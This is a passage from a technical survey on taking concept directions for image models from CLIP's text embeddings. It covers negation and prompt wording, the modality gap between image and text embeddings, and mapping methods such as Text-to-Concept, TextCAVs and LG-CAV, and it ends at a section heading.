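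When two prompt vectors have length one and cosine *c*, their difference has a cosine of √((1 − *c*) / 2) with the first. This is 1 for exact opposites. At the average centred cosine for each type of pair, it is about 0.66 for antonyms and 0.44 for negations. Subtraction is supposed to remove what the two prompts share, so a low value isn't a fault by itself. But "striped" and "not striped" share the concept of stripes, so subtracting one from the other removes some of that concept too.

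In an extreme case, "not" would add the same vector **n** to every prompt. "Striped" minus "not striped" would then be −**n**, and so would "furry" minus "not furry". Both directions would detect the absence of the word "not" and contain no information about either concept. CLIP's actual embeddings needn't be this regular, but the high cosines suggest a problem of this kind. (Centring the prompts doesn't solve it, because subtracting the same mean from both leaves their difference unchanged until one rescales them.)

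*Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this contrast on photographs, using two prompts for each of 40 facial attributes. One prompt affirms the attribute and the other negates it, as in "a person not wearing glasses". CLIP chose the correct prompt 60.8% of the time, with equal weight given to images with and without the attribute, compared with 50% for guessing. By the algebra above, this tests whether the projection onto the prompt difference has the correct sign.

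The result may understate how well these directions rank images. For example, if nearly every face scores higher with the positive prompt, the accuracy will be close to 50% even if the gap between the two prompts' scores is largest for people with glasses. Some attributes may also be hard to recognise with any prompt. Park and colleagues compare the result with CLIP's 73.4% on ImageNet, but that comparison doesn't separate the difficulty of the attributes from the difficulty of negation.

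Park and colleagues attribute this weakness with negation to the training captions. In LAION-400M, a public collection often used to train models like CLIP, only 0.70% of captions contain a negation, and many of those negations don't describe the picture. For example, one photograph of ribs has a caption about a cooking technique that will not fail. To test this explanation, Park and colleagues generated 229,000 image-caption pairs with accurate negations and used them to train only the text encoder further. One CLIP model's accuracy on a test of whether an object is present or absent rose from 66.9% to 79.6%, with almost no change on ImageNet. Since the image encoder didn't change, at least part of the weakness was in the text embeddings.

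The word "not" does clearly affect activations earlier in the text encoder. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fits linear classifiers to these activations to tell captions from their negated versions. At the fourth layer, the classifiers are at least 99% accurate for every CLIP model tested, and middle layers encode negation better than late ones. This accuracy shows that negation can be detected, but not that adding "not" moves the representation of "striped" away from stripes.

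Further training can also cause the reverse problem. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) finds that CoNCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on negated captions, places the negated captions of different objects close to a single point. In such a model, "not striped" and "not furry" would have almost the same embedding, so subtracting either would work much like subtracting a neutral prompt. That is still better than subtracting an embedding close to that of "striped", which would remove most of the concept.

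A neutral prompt is therefore the safer default for a standard CLIP model. An opposite is useful when the concept has one and the images lie between the two. Many concepts have no opposite, and Bhalla and colleagues give "tiger" as an example.

### How much does the wording matter?

Text directions have an advantage over directions from images because the same prompt always gives the same vector. Kim, Oh and colleagues computed CAVs for "stripe" from two random selections of images, and the cosine between them was only 0.73. Text avoids this sampling error, but two people who describe the same concept differently will get different directions.

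*Hyper3-CLIP* (2026) reports an extreme case in a CLIP-like model trained with hyperbolic geometry. The model's average accuracy on three datasets of food, birds and flowers was 3.26% with the short prompts that usually accompany the test and 42.11% with prompts of the form "a photo of a {}". A likely reason is that very short prompts were unlike the longer phrases it was trained on. Radford and colleagues had a milder version of the problem with CLIP, because few of its training captions were single words.

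A template that helps on average can still make individual results worse. *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (2025) finds that templates raised CLIP's average accuracy over eleven datasets from 62.12% to 64.00%, but also made it misclassify 4.93% of the images it had classified correctly from the class names alone. The best template overall may therefore not be the best one for finding a particular concept's direction.

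Volkov and colleagues report that SigLIP 2 would reach 90.0% on ImageNet instead of 85.0% if each class used its best template. But finding those templates requires labelled images, and the choice can fit mistakes in the labels. For the class "polecat", the origami template scored 84% and the next best only 52%, although the dataset contains no origami polecats. Only 32% of the images in that class have the correct label.

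Better wording seems mostly to help in choosing a better direction within the space the text embeddings already span. *DEFTS* (2026) projects images into the space spanned by the text embeddings of all the classes, then assigns each image to the class with the nearest average. These averages come from labelled images, so the method doesn't depend on the text embeddings pointing in the right directions. Better templates steadily improved ordinary zero-shot accuracy but made little difference to this method's accuracy.

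### Words with more than one meaning

Sometimes the concept's name causes more trouble than the template. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites "maillot", which appears in the names of two classes, one for dancers' tights and one for a bathing suit. OpenAI rewrote the list of class names for its CLIP experiments. In Volkov and colleagues' tests of SigLIP 2 without templates, the rewritten names raised accuracy from 81.1% to 83.5%. Averaging over templates then added only 1.5 points.

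The usual remedy for an ambiguous word is to add context to the prompt. Radford and colleagues used "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet." so that "boxer" would mean the dog. *Bridging Lexical Ambiguity and Vision* (2026), a review, describes the same approach for "bat", with one prompt about a bat used in sports and another about a bat hanging upside down. But added context such as "used in sports" may also pull the direction toward stadiums and players. Using the same context in the contrast prompt, for example "a photo of a thing used in sports", should reduce this effect.

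Using a different template for each type of concept helps in the same way. Kim, Oh and colleagues write the colour orange as "A photo of orange object" and the fruit as "A photo of object along with orange".

When a language model writes the texts, it can describe the wrong meaning of a word before CLIP is involved. Mirza and colleagues asked one to describe "banded" and "braided", two classes in a texture dataset, and got descriptions of a snake and a hairstyle. Asking about a "banded texture" fixed this. On that dataset, their classifier was 51.1% accurate, compared with 44.3% for an earlier method that used general questions.

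### Concepts that captions rarely mention

No wording of a prompt helps much if training did little to teach the text encoder which images show the concept. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, study a simplified model in which the image embeddings are fixed and each concept's text embedding can be any vector. With a linear version of the contrastive loss, the best text embedding points approximately from the average of all the image embeddings towards the average for images whose captions name the concept. This is close to a difference of means, with captions in place of hand labels. The result helps explain why a prompt can replace a set of concept images, and why a prompt might fail when few captions use the word.

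In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result for another idealised form of contrastive training: if captions systematically omit a property, the best representations don't depend on it, even when the images show it clearly. For example, if captions gave colours but never textures, the final embeddings would contain no direction for "striped", and labelled images couldn't reveal one either. Real captions mention most properties at least sometimes, so in practice we need to know how often captions must mention a property for the embeddings to represent it.

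How often a concept appears in the training data is a reasonable guide to zero-shot performance across a large set of concepts, but a poor one for a single concept. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) finds that zero-shot performance rises linearly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency, so each equal improvement takes, say, ten times as many examples. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) finds only a weak correlation between the frequency of individual ImageNet classes and CLIP's accuracy on them, with good results for some rare classes. These findings can both be true because the first comes from grouping concepts by frequency, which averages out the differences between individual concepts.

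A concept is also easier for the model to learn if it looks similar in different pictures. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that "black" occurs in 3.2% of the captions in LAION, and black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour. Relations in time are harder because captions seldom mention them and "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". By this reasoning, "striped" should be one of the easier concepts, since stripes look much the same on a shirt and on a zebra.

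If a concept is common but the name chosen for it is rare, another name can help. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) asks ChatGPT for synonyms of each class name, counts how often each appears in the training captions, and uses the most frequent one in the prompt. This change alone considerably improved recognition of some ImageNet classes, and choosing the synonym required no labelled images.

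## Do directions taken from text fit the embeddings of images?

The modality gap is the separation between CLIP's image embeddings and its text embeddings. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured it on 5,000 photographs with captions by subtracting the average text embedding from the average image embedding:

**g** = mean(**x**) − mean(**t**)

For CLIP, the gap vector **g** has length 0.82. All embeddings have length one, so the largest possible distance between two of them is 2.

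Another measure is how accurately a linear classifier can tell image embeddings from text embeddings. An accuracy of 50% is chance, and 100% means a flat boundary separates the two completely. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, measured 100% accuracy for a CLIP model they had trained further with CLIP's usual loss.

The gap between images and texts is large compared with the differences between images. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023, *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*) found an average distance of 1.18 between a photograph and its own caption, or a cosine of about 0.30. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.47 between two random photographs. So a photograph of a zebra may well be closer to a photograph of a kitchen than to the caption "a zebra". Zero-shot classification can still work because it compares the image only with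 texts, and the gap separates the image from all of them.

### Why a prompt difference can survive the gap

As a simplified example, suppose embeddings have three numbers. The first stands for stripes and the second for spots. The third is 0.8 for every text and −0.8 for every image. The prompt "a striped object" has the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8), "a spotted object" has (0, 0.6, 0.8), and a photograph of a shirt with stripes and a few spots has (0.48, 0.36, −0.8).

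The photograph's cosine is 0.288 − 0.64 = −0.352 with the striped prompt and 0.216 − 0.64 = −0.424 with the spotted prompt. Both are negative, although the shirt has stripes and spots. Subtracting the spotted prompt from the striped one gives (0.6, −0.6, 0), where the third number cancels because it is the same in both prompts. The dot product of this difference with the photograph is 0.072, which is positive and correctly indicates more stripes than spots.

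For this to work, the gap must be nearly the same vector for every prompt. If the spotted prompt were (0, 0.714, 0.7) instead, the difference between the prompts would have 0.1 left in its third number. This would lower the photograph's score by 0.08 to −0.049, making the shirt seem more spotted than striped. All the images have −0.8 as their third number, so every score would fall by 0.08 and the order of the images along this direction would stay the same. The order could change only if the images also differed in their third number.

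Zhang and colleagues checked how constant the gap is in CLIP. For each class of object, they subtracted the average text embedding from the average image embedding and compared the result with the overall gap. The average cosine between the two was 0.94 on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, and 0.83 on ImageNet. It was 0.70 for single photographs and their captions on COCO.

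The figure of 0.70 means that a typical photograph and its caption differ by about 0.83 along the average gap and by about 0.84 at right angles to it. Some of the perpendicular difference is unavoidable because a caption mentions only a few of the things in a picture. Averaging over a class removes much of this difference. A single prompt provides no such averaging on the text side, which is another reason to average over several templates.

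### Where the gap comes from

Liang and colleagues give two causes, one of them present before training. A network with random weights produces similar vectors for all inputs. In a randomly initialised ResNet, an image network, the average cosine between two embeddings was 0.99. They prove that a random layer that sets negative numbers to zero usually increases the cosine between two inputs, so a deep network confines its outputs to a narrow cone. Different random weights give a different cone, even for the same inputs, so CLIP's two encoders start with two different cones.

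The other cause is the contrastive loss, which multiplies the cosines by a common factor that reaches 100 by the end of CLIP's training. At that factor, the loss increased when Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other. With smaller factors, closing the gap lowered the loss, and further training with a factor of 10 or 1 greatly reduced the gap or closed it.

To see how much each cause contributes, they trained two CLIP models from scratch on COCO. One started with a gap of 1.19 and ended with 1.30. The other started with its text embeddings aligned to its image embeddings, which left a gap of 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75.

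Fahim and colleagues removed the difference in modality by replacing the text encoder with a second image encoder. They gave both encoders the same 2,048 photographs and made their embeddings overlap at the start. After training, a linear classifier could tell the two encoders' embeddings apart perfectly. Fahim and colleagues conclude that the loss itself creates the gap, which they call a "contrastive gap". However, the two encoders' average embeddings were only 0.06 apart at the end, so the experiment explains why the two sets of embeddings are separable but not why CLIP's offset is so large.

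Another explanation for the modality gap, from Schrodi and colleagues, is that captions contain less information than images. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews the competing explanations and concludes that researchers still lack a mechanistic understanding of how the gap emerges.

### What text embeddings inherit from images

The simplified model of Nguyen and colleagues, with its fixed image embeddings, also produces a gap. With a loss similar to CLIP's and a strong penalty on the length of the text embeddings, the text embedding of concept *k* points approximately along

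**μ**ₖ − ξₖ **μ**

where **μ**ₖ is the average of the images whose captions name the concept and **μ** is the average of all images. Image embeddings contain the common part **μ**, while text embeddings have a multiple of it subtracted, so the two end up in different regions.

The multiple is ξₖ = (1 + *n̄* / *n*ₖ) / 2, where *n*ₖ is the number of captions that name the concept and *n̄* is the average number per concept. It is 1 for a concept of average frequency, 5.5 for one that is ten times rarer and 0.55 for one that is ten times more common. If "striped" is common in captions and "herringbone" is rare, the text embeddings of the two prompts contain different amounts of **μ**, so some of it remains when one is subtracted from the other. Whether this happens in CLIP is an open question, because the model behind the formula leaves out the scaling to length one and assumes a strong penalty.

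The same mechanism can transfer the arrangement of the images to the texts. Nguyen and colleagues used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns from general to specific, to check, for example, whether "dog" is closer to "labrador" than to concepts outside its branch, such as "cat". In the image embeddings of a trained CLIP model, an average of 3% of the outside concepts broke this order. With random weights, the figure was 28%, about the same as for raw pixels (27%). Text embeddings followed the order much less closely than image embeddings before training, but followed it well afterwards.

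Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to captions that use general words for specific things. People write "dog" under pictures of labradors and corgis, so training pulls the embedding of "dog" towards the average of both. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the text embeddings break the order no more often than the image embeddings break or nearly break it. In synthetic data, shuffling the general words among the images led to many more errors in the text embeddings, even though each word was as common as before.

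The model also predicts that concepts no caption names all receive the same text embedding, so the prompt difference between any two of them would be zero.

### Centring and its limits

*Centring* subtracts the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average text embedding from every text embedding. If the image average in the earlier example is (0, 0, −0.8) and the text average is (0, 0, 0.8), the photograph becomes (0.48, 0.36, 0) and the prompts become (0.6, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0). The cosines between the photograph and the two prompts rise from −0.352 and −0.424 to 0.8 and 0.6.

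Centring does little when the direction is the difference between two prompts. The average text embedding cancels out, and subtracting the average image embedding shifts every image's score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change unless one also rescales the images. Centring is more useful for a single prompt, where subtracting the average text embedding has the same effect as subtracting a neutral prompt.

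The result depends on which images and texts are averaged. The average embedding of eighty templates filled with ImageNet's class names differs from that of captions people wrote, and using the wrong average removes only part of the gap.

Centring also aligns only the averages of the caption and image embeddings, and the two sets can still differ in shape. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* by measuring the distance from each caption to its tenth-nearest image, and from each image to its tenth-nearest image. These distances would be similar if the two sets overlapped fully, but they remained clearly different after centring.

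Closing the gap may not always be desirable, either. Liang and colleagues varied the gap in CLIP to find the distance at which it classified best. A larger gap raised accuracy from 90.1% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, while a smaller gap raised it from 54.1% to 56.5% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. These gains are small and may come partly from choosing the best distance for each dataset. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) cites an analysis in which closing the gap mainly helped with matching images to captions, while classification depended more on how evenly the embeddings were spread. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) also concludes that the gap's effects and the right remedy vary by task.

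### Training on one modality and testing on the other

A more direct test is to fit a classifier to embeddings of one modality and apply it to the other. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works perfectly for a linear classifier under three conditions. The gap between image and text embeddings must be the same for every pair, it must be at right angles to the differences between image embeddings, and the image embeddings must average to zero apart from their component along the gap.

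The proof is for a classifier fitted by least squares with a penalty on its weights. A weight along the gap would add the same amount to every training image's score, which wouldn't help tell the classes apart, so the penalty drives that weight to zero. Since an image and its caption differ only along the gap, the classifier gives them the same score.

CLIP meets these conditions only approximately, so Zhang and colleagues also ran the test. On ImageNet, they trained on 40,000 images or on 64,000 prompts made from 80 templates. On COCO, the task was identifying which of 80 kinds of object were in a photograph, or in the scene its caption described. The COCO scores are macro F1, which combines the share of reported objects that are present with the share of present objects that are reported, averaged over the 80 kinds.

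| Dataset and training data | Same modality | Other modality | Other modality, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained on images | 70.9% | 85.2% | 87.5% |
| ImageNet, trained on text | 99.7% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| COCO, trained on images | 67.9% | 54.3% | 61.7% |
| COCO, trained on text | 66.3% | 48.3% | 47.7% |

Label-free methods rely on transfer from text to images. On ImageNet, a classifier trained on text was only 49.5% accurate on images, but this is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so directions taken from text do fit image embeddings to some extent. A classifier trained on images was 85.2% accurate on text, higher than its accuracy on images, but the text prompts contain the class name, which makes them much easier to classify than photographs.

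Centring added only one percentage point, which suggests that a constant offset wasn't the main problem. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the prompts being too similar. A classifier can tell them apart by the class name alone, so it learns nothing about how much photographs of the same thing vary. This may be why Mirza and colleagues added random noise to their text embeddings before fitting a classifier.

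COCO's captions are more varied, since people wrote them about particular photographs, but the classifier trained on text still lost 18 points. Centring slightly lowered its macro F1 but raised its micro F1, which pools all the decisions, from 53.2% to 57.8%, so it probably helped with the more common objects.

F1 may also make text directions look worse than they are. The classifier has to decide whether each object is present, so if all its scores for "bicycle" are too low, it misses bicycles even when it ranks the photographs perfectly. Text directions might therefore work better for sorting images by a concept than the table suggests.

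### Which object is red?

Some information is present in both image and text embeddings but represented differently in each, such as which shape has which colour in a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested whether CLIP could match an image to the correct caption rather than one with the colours swapped. CLIP was right 58% of the time on images of simple shapes, and 53% and 50% of the time on two sets of animal images, compared with 50% for guessing.

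They then trained separate linear probes on image embeddings and on text embeddings. Each probe predicted an attribute of one particular object, such as the colour of the cube. To rule out memorisation, they tested the probes on combinations of object and attribute that were not in the training data. Accuracy was 95% to 99% for images and 99% to 100% for text. So both kinds of embedding contain the information that CLIP fails to use when it compares them.

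Guessing would give about 12% for the simple shapes, but a better baseline comes from encoders that Koishigarina and colleagues trained to register only which attributes were present, without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP's 96% for images is well above this baseline, but its 100% for text is only 15 points above it.

If a text direction for "the cube is red" fitted the images, the weights of the image probe and the text probe would point in similar directions. The cosines between them were only 0.20, 0.18 and 0.09 on the three datasets, which correspond to angles of about 78 to 85 degrees. Koishigarina and colleagues then multiplied every text embedding by a single matrix, which they had trained to match images with their correct captions and reject the swapped ones.

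| Dataset | Probe cosine before | Probe cosine after | Correct caption before | Correct caption after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple shapes) | 0.20 | 0.75 | 58% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 0.18 | 0.78 | 53% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, positions randomised) | 0.09 | 0.65 | 50% | 94% |

CLIP's near-random choice of captions shows that the mismatch is real, because that choice depends only on the sign of the dot product between the image's embedding and the difference between the two captions' embeddings. The low cosines alone would not be enough to show this, since the weights of two classifiers can point in different directions even if the colour shifts images and texts in the same way.

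For label-free work, this means a direction for "red" may be usable where one for "the cube is red" is not. The matrix can repair the direction, but training it on these datasets required images with captions that give each object's attributes, which are effectively labels. Training on ordinary captions from COCO helped less, raising accuracy on one test with swapped words from 62% to 74%. The correction also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying images of single objects.

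### Shared and modality-specific directions

Dhimoïla and colleagues looked for the directions that images and texts have in common. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and represents each embedding as a weighted sum of a few of them, here about 20. For each of six contrastive models, they trained one on a million embeddings. They also rewarded it slightly during training for using the same dictionary vectors, with similar weights, for an image and its caption.

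Most of the dictionary vectors were shared between images and texts. They typically stood for things like colours, objects and actions, and had moderate weights in both modalities. Others occurred almost exclusively with images or with texts, and reflected things like badly cropped pictures or the way names are written. A few of these had very large weights and acted like a constant offset, which accounts for much of the gap between image and text embeddings.

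Removing all the modality-specific vectors nearly closed the gap. Dhimoïla and colleagues report that this didn't harm the matching of images with captions, but their measure of the loss in matching performance was 0.125 for the smaller of the two original CLIP models, compared with at most 0.021 for the other five models.

In artificial data where the two modalities had no identical vectors, the reward made no difference to how well the autoencoder recovered the true dictionary. This suggests that the reward does not make the autoencoder learn shared vectors that aren't in the data. When the modalities did have some identical vectors, the reward raised the accuracy of matching learned vectors to true ones from 29% to 52%, so the dictionary was still far from exact even in a simple case. The autoencoders also missed 12% to 26% of the variance in the real embeddings, and that part may contain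 some concepts.

This affects prompt differences because two prompts can differ in their text-specific parts as well as in the concept. If those parts are at right angles to all image embeddings, they add nothing to an image's dot product with the direction, but they still make the direction longer, so scaling it to length one shrinks every score. If someone adds the direction to an image embedding, for example to turn a ruby into a sapphire, the text-specific part moves the result away from the embeddings of real images. Using only the shared vectors reduced this problem in all six models, although the edited embeddings still weren't entirely like those of real images.

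The shared and specific directions needn't line up with the individual numbers in an embedding. In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) sorted the 1,024 numbers in a large CLIP model's embeddings by whether they were usually larger for images or for texts. They counted 426 as image-dominant, 554 as text-dominant and only 44 as cross-modal, although elsewhere they describe the cross-modal numbers as the majority. Setting the image-dominant numbers to zero lowered accuracy on an image classification task from 77.6% to 75.0%, but setting 426 random numbers to zero lowered it to 75.7%. Deleting individual numbers is therefore a poor way to remove what is specific to one modality.

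## How can text supply directions for models outside the shared text-image space?

Most image classifiers have no text encoder, so a prompt can't be compared directly with their activations. Text embeddings from another model, such as CLIP, often differ in size from the classifier's activations. The last activation of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers, while the embeddings of a common version of CLIP have 512. Even if the sizes matched, the tenth number in one model would not correspond to the tenth number in the other.

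Unlabelled photographs can link the target model and CLIP. Each photograph gives an activation **a** from the target model and an embedding **x** from CLIP. Three methods from 2023 and 2024 use these pairs. Text-to-Concept maps the target model's activations into CLIP's space, TextCAVs maps text from CLIP's space into the target model's, and LG-CAV fits a vector in the target model whose scores approximate CLIP's.

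### Text-to-Concept: from the target model to CLIP

*Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* uses an *affine map*, which multiplies the activation by a matrix **G** and adds a constant vector **b**. The method chooses **G** and **b** by least squares, minimising

(1/*N*) Σ ‖**Ga**ᵢ + **b** − **x**ᵢ‖²

over *N* images. The map then predicts, from the target model's activation, the embedding CLIP would give the same image.

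A more flexible map might predict better, but it could also change what the activation represents. An affine map can only mix and rescale the numbers it receives, so if a mapped activation shows whether an object is striped, a linear probe could have detected that from the original activation.

To score images for a concept such as "in a tree", one embeds the phrase with CLIP's text encoder, averages over templates and takes the cosine with each mapped activation. New concepts need no further training. Apart from the scaling to length one, the score is

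**t** · (**Ga** + **b**) = (**G**ᵀ**t**) · **a** + **t** · **b**

where **t** is the text embedding and **G**ᵀ is **G** with its rows and columns exchanged. The last term is the same for every image. So the method implicitly gives a concept direction in the target model's own activation space, **G**ᵀ**t**.

The researchers fitted the maps to ImageNet's training images without using the labels. In tests with another image network instead of CLIP, fitting them to about a fifth of the images, or to the images from about a third of the classes, was enough.

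They also fitted the map with labels, so that each mapped activation would be closest to the text embedding of the correct ImageNet class. This raised zero-shot accuracy by about 5 percentage points on tasks related to ImageNet but lowered it by about 11 points on unrelated ones such as textures and shapes, probably because a map trained only to separate the classes can discard other information. The version without labels is therefore better for finding directions for arbitrary concepts, and it avoids the work of labelling.

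### Which concepts survive the mapping?

The clearest test used RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs from ten classes with labels for 28 attributes. The researchers mapped the activations of a ResNet-50 to CLIP, scored each image for each attribute and used the attribute labels only to check the scores. The average AUC was 0.8. The scores were best for attributes that name a part of an object, with some almost perfect, and worst for colours.

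They also used the 28 scores to build a *concept bottleneck model*, which first scores an image for a list of concepts and then predicts its class from those scores alone. Training the final step required class labels but no attribute labels. The model was 93.8% accurate, compared with 94.5% for a classifier that received the correct attributes. It misclassified one truck as a ship, apparently because of the blue sky.

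In another test, networks trained only on ImageNet had to name broader categories they had never learned as classes. Self-supervised networks, which train without labels, reached 85% accuracy when choosing between 17 categories. But most networks were barely better than chance at recognising digits. *Text-To-Concept* suggests that these networks may not represent what distinguishes one digit from another, since that is of little use for ImageNet. The map could also have lost these differences, because they seldom mattered in the photographs used to fit it. Training a probe on the original activations, using labelled digits, would help to separate these explanations.

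Most of the networks did better than the CLIP model itself on a colour test, although the results for colours on RIVAL10 were poor. The colour test consisted of only 11 plain patches, one for each colour, so a single patch was worth 9 percentage points. A patch also contains nothing except its colour, whereas a photograph of a red truck may be mostly blue sky.

### TextCAVs: from CLIP to the target model

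Nicolson and colleagues wanted to measure how a concept affects a classifier's output. For that they needed a vector in the target model's space, which they could multiply with the gradient of a class score. They therefore fitted a map **H** from CLIP to the target model, as well as a map **G** in the opposite direction. Leaving out any constants, the *reconstruction loss* for an image is

‖**Hx** − **a**‖² + ‖**Ga** − **x**‖²

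This loss can't include texts, because the target model has no activation for a sentence. Nicolson and colleagues bring texts in through a *cycle loss*, which penalises any change when a vector goes through both maps and returns to its original space:

‖**HGa** − **a**‖ + ‖**GHx** − **x**‖ + ‖**GHt** − **t**‖

After training, the concept vector for a text is simply **Ht**.

The last term encourages **H** to preserve the information in text embeddings, but it doesn't ensure that **H** maps a text to the right place. For example, **H** could map the part of an embedding that separates texts from images to almost any direction, as long as **G** mapped it back. The reconstruction loss does little to prevent this, because image embeddings may vary little along that part.

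If this part is the same for every text, it adds the same amount to every concept's derivative for a given class. That would not change the ranking of concepts, but it could give some derivatives the wrong sign. Mapping the difference between two prompts, instead of a single prompt, would remove the shared part.

### Why the last layer needs no images

Nicolson and colleagues use the activation just before the classifier's final layer. From there, the score for class *k* is

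*z*ₖ = **w**ₖ · **a** + *b*ₖ

so its gradient is **w**ₖ, whatever the image. The directional derivative is therefore **w**ₖ · **Ht** for every photograph. Once **H** exists, the calculation needs only the text and the classifier's weights.

Since the derivative is the same for every image, a TCAV score at this layer can only be 0 or 1, so Nicolson and colleagues rank concepts by the size of the derivative instead. At earlier layers, the gradient usually depends on the image, so the method would need images again. Nicolson and colleagues tested only the last layer.

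One experiment ranked candidate concepts from a language model for individual classes of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The highest-ranked concepts for "bullfrog" included "green frog" and "toad", and for "cellphone" they included "mp3 player" and "cordless phone". These are sensible, but many are similar objects, so they don't show which visible features the classifier relies on.

TextCAVs came third in a competition to find *trojans*, which are faults deliberately planted in a network. Nicolson and colleagues used it to identify all four of the competition's secret trojans.

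### A planted bias in chest X-rays

They then trained two networks to recognise conditions in chest X-rays, including atelectasis, a collapse of lung tissue, and deliberately biased one of them. They removed from its training data every patient who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. All the remaining atelectasis patients had a device, so the network could use devices as a shortcut.

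Nicolson and colleagues linked each network to BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-like model for medical images and text. They then ranked their report sentences by the derivative for atelectasis and judged the top 50.

| Sentences among the top 50 for atelectasis | Standard network | Biased network |
|---|---|---|
| Related to atelectasis | 28 | 2 |
| Related to support devices | 13 | 44 |

Sentences for the other conditions changed much less. The share of relevant sentences for an enlarged heart, for example, fell from 94% to 90%. This suggests that the directions reflected the particular bias and not just a general decline in the network.

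Test accuracy could have been misleading here. The biased network's AUC for atelectasis was 0.68 on ordinary test images, below the standard network's 0.73, but it was 0.81 on test images with the same bias. A hospital whose own data had this bias would have seen only the higher figure, while the list of sentences would have pointed to the devices.

However, the planted bias was extreme, because every atelectasis patient had a device. A weaker bias would be harder to detect, since the standard network had 13 device sentences. Some of these may reflect a real reliance on devices, and others may be noise. Nicolson and colleagues name the map and the gradient as possible sources of noise but didn't measure how much either contributes.

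### LG-CAV: imitating CLIP's scores

Huang and colleagues fit each concept's vector **v** separately, using a set of unlabelled *probe images*. The method minimises

(1/*N*) Σ (cos(**v**, **a**ᵢ) − cos(**t**, **x**ᵢ))²

For each concept, they used equal numbers of images with the highest and lowest CLIP scores. This worked better than choosing images at random, probably because a random sample contains few examples of an uncommon concept.

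The loss has a problem with scale. CLIP's cosines between a text and various images may all lie close together, while cosines in the target model have a different average and a wider spread. *Gaussian alignment* adjusts CLIP's scores in three steps:

1. Compute the cosine between every pair of probe images in the target model, and find the mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂ of these cosines.
2. Find the mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ of CLIP's scores for the concept.
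3. Replace each CLIP score *s* with (*s* − μ₁) / σ₁ × σ₂ + μ₂.

Suppose CLIP's scores for "striped" have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.02, while the cosines in the target model have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A photograph with a CLIP score of 0.25 is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so its new score is 0.60 + 2.5 × 0.10 = 0.85. This rescaling keeps the images in the same order.

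In an ordinary regression, this adjustment wouldn't affect the direction. Multiplying the scores would only change the vector's length, and adding a number to them would only change the constant term. But a cosine doesn't depend on the vector's length, and the LG-CAV loss has no constant term. To match scores that are very close together, **v** would have to point mostly along directions in which the activations hardly vary, which may have nothing to do with stripes.

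Step 1 assumes that a concept vector's cosines with images are distributed roughly like the cosines between images. This is a convenient guess, because nobody knows the right distribution before fitting the vector.

### How label-free is LG-CAV?

The table shows how accurately vectors for ResNet-18 separated images with a concept from images without it, averaged over the 468 concepts in the reduced Broden collection.

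| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original CAV | 68.9% |
| Text-to-Concept | 70.0% |
| LG-CAV without alignment | 67.2% |
| LG-CAV with Gaussian alignment | 74.9% |
| The same, averaging several prompts | 76.4% |
| The same, weighting the probe images (full method) | 77.5% |

**All the LG-CAV figures come from training with 10 positive and 10 negative labelled images per concept.** Huang and colleagues added the imitation loss to the usual loss for a classifier trained on those 20 images. The weighting in the last row also needs labels, because it favours probe images that are about equally similar to all the positive examples. So the table shows that CLIP can improve a CAV when labelled images are scarce, but not how accurate LG-CAV is without them.

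Without alignment, guidance from CLIP gave slightly worse results than the labelled images alone. Alignment added an average of 5.8 percentage points across nine networks, more than either of the other two additions to the method. The full method outperformed the original CAV by amounts ranging from about 3 points for VGG-13 to more than 8 for ResNet-18.

A larger CLIP model didn't necessarily help. The largest version Huang and colleagues tried gave the 77.5% in the table, while a smaller one gave 78.2%. They suggest that the smaller model, which divides an image into larger patches, is less sensitive to local details and easier for another network to imitate. EVA-CLIP, a variant of CLIP with improved training, gave the best result, 79.9%.

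Huang and colleagues also trained vectors without any positive or negative examples, using descriptions of 40 ImageNet classes such as "a fox animal with a long, bushy tail". For each description, they checked how many of CLIP's 50 top-ranked test images were among the new vector's top 100. On average, 73% to 86% were, depending on the network, compared with about 5% for random vectors. This is good evidence that a vector can imitate CLIP without labels. But the test treats CLIP's rankings as correct, so it wouldn't reveal a mistake the vector copied from CLIP.

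### Does each concept need its own fit?

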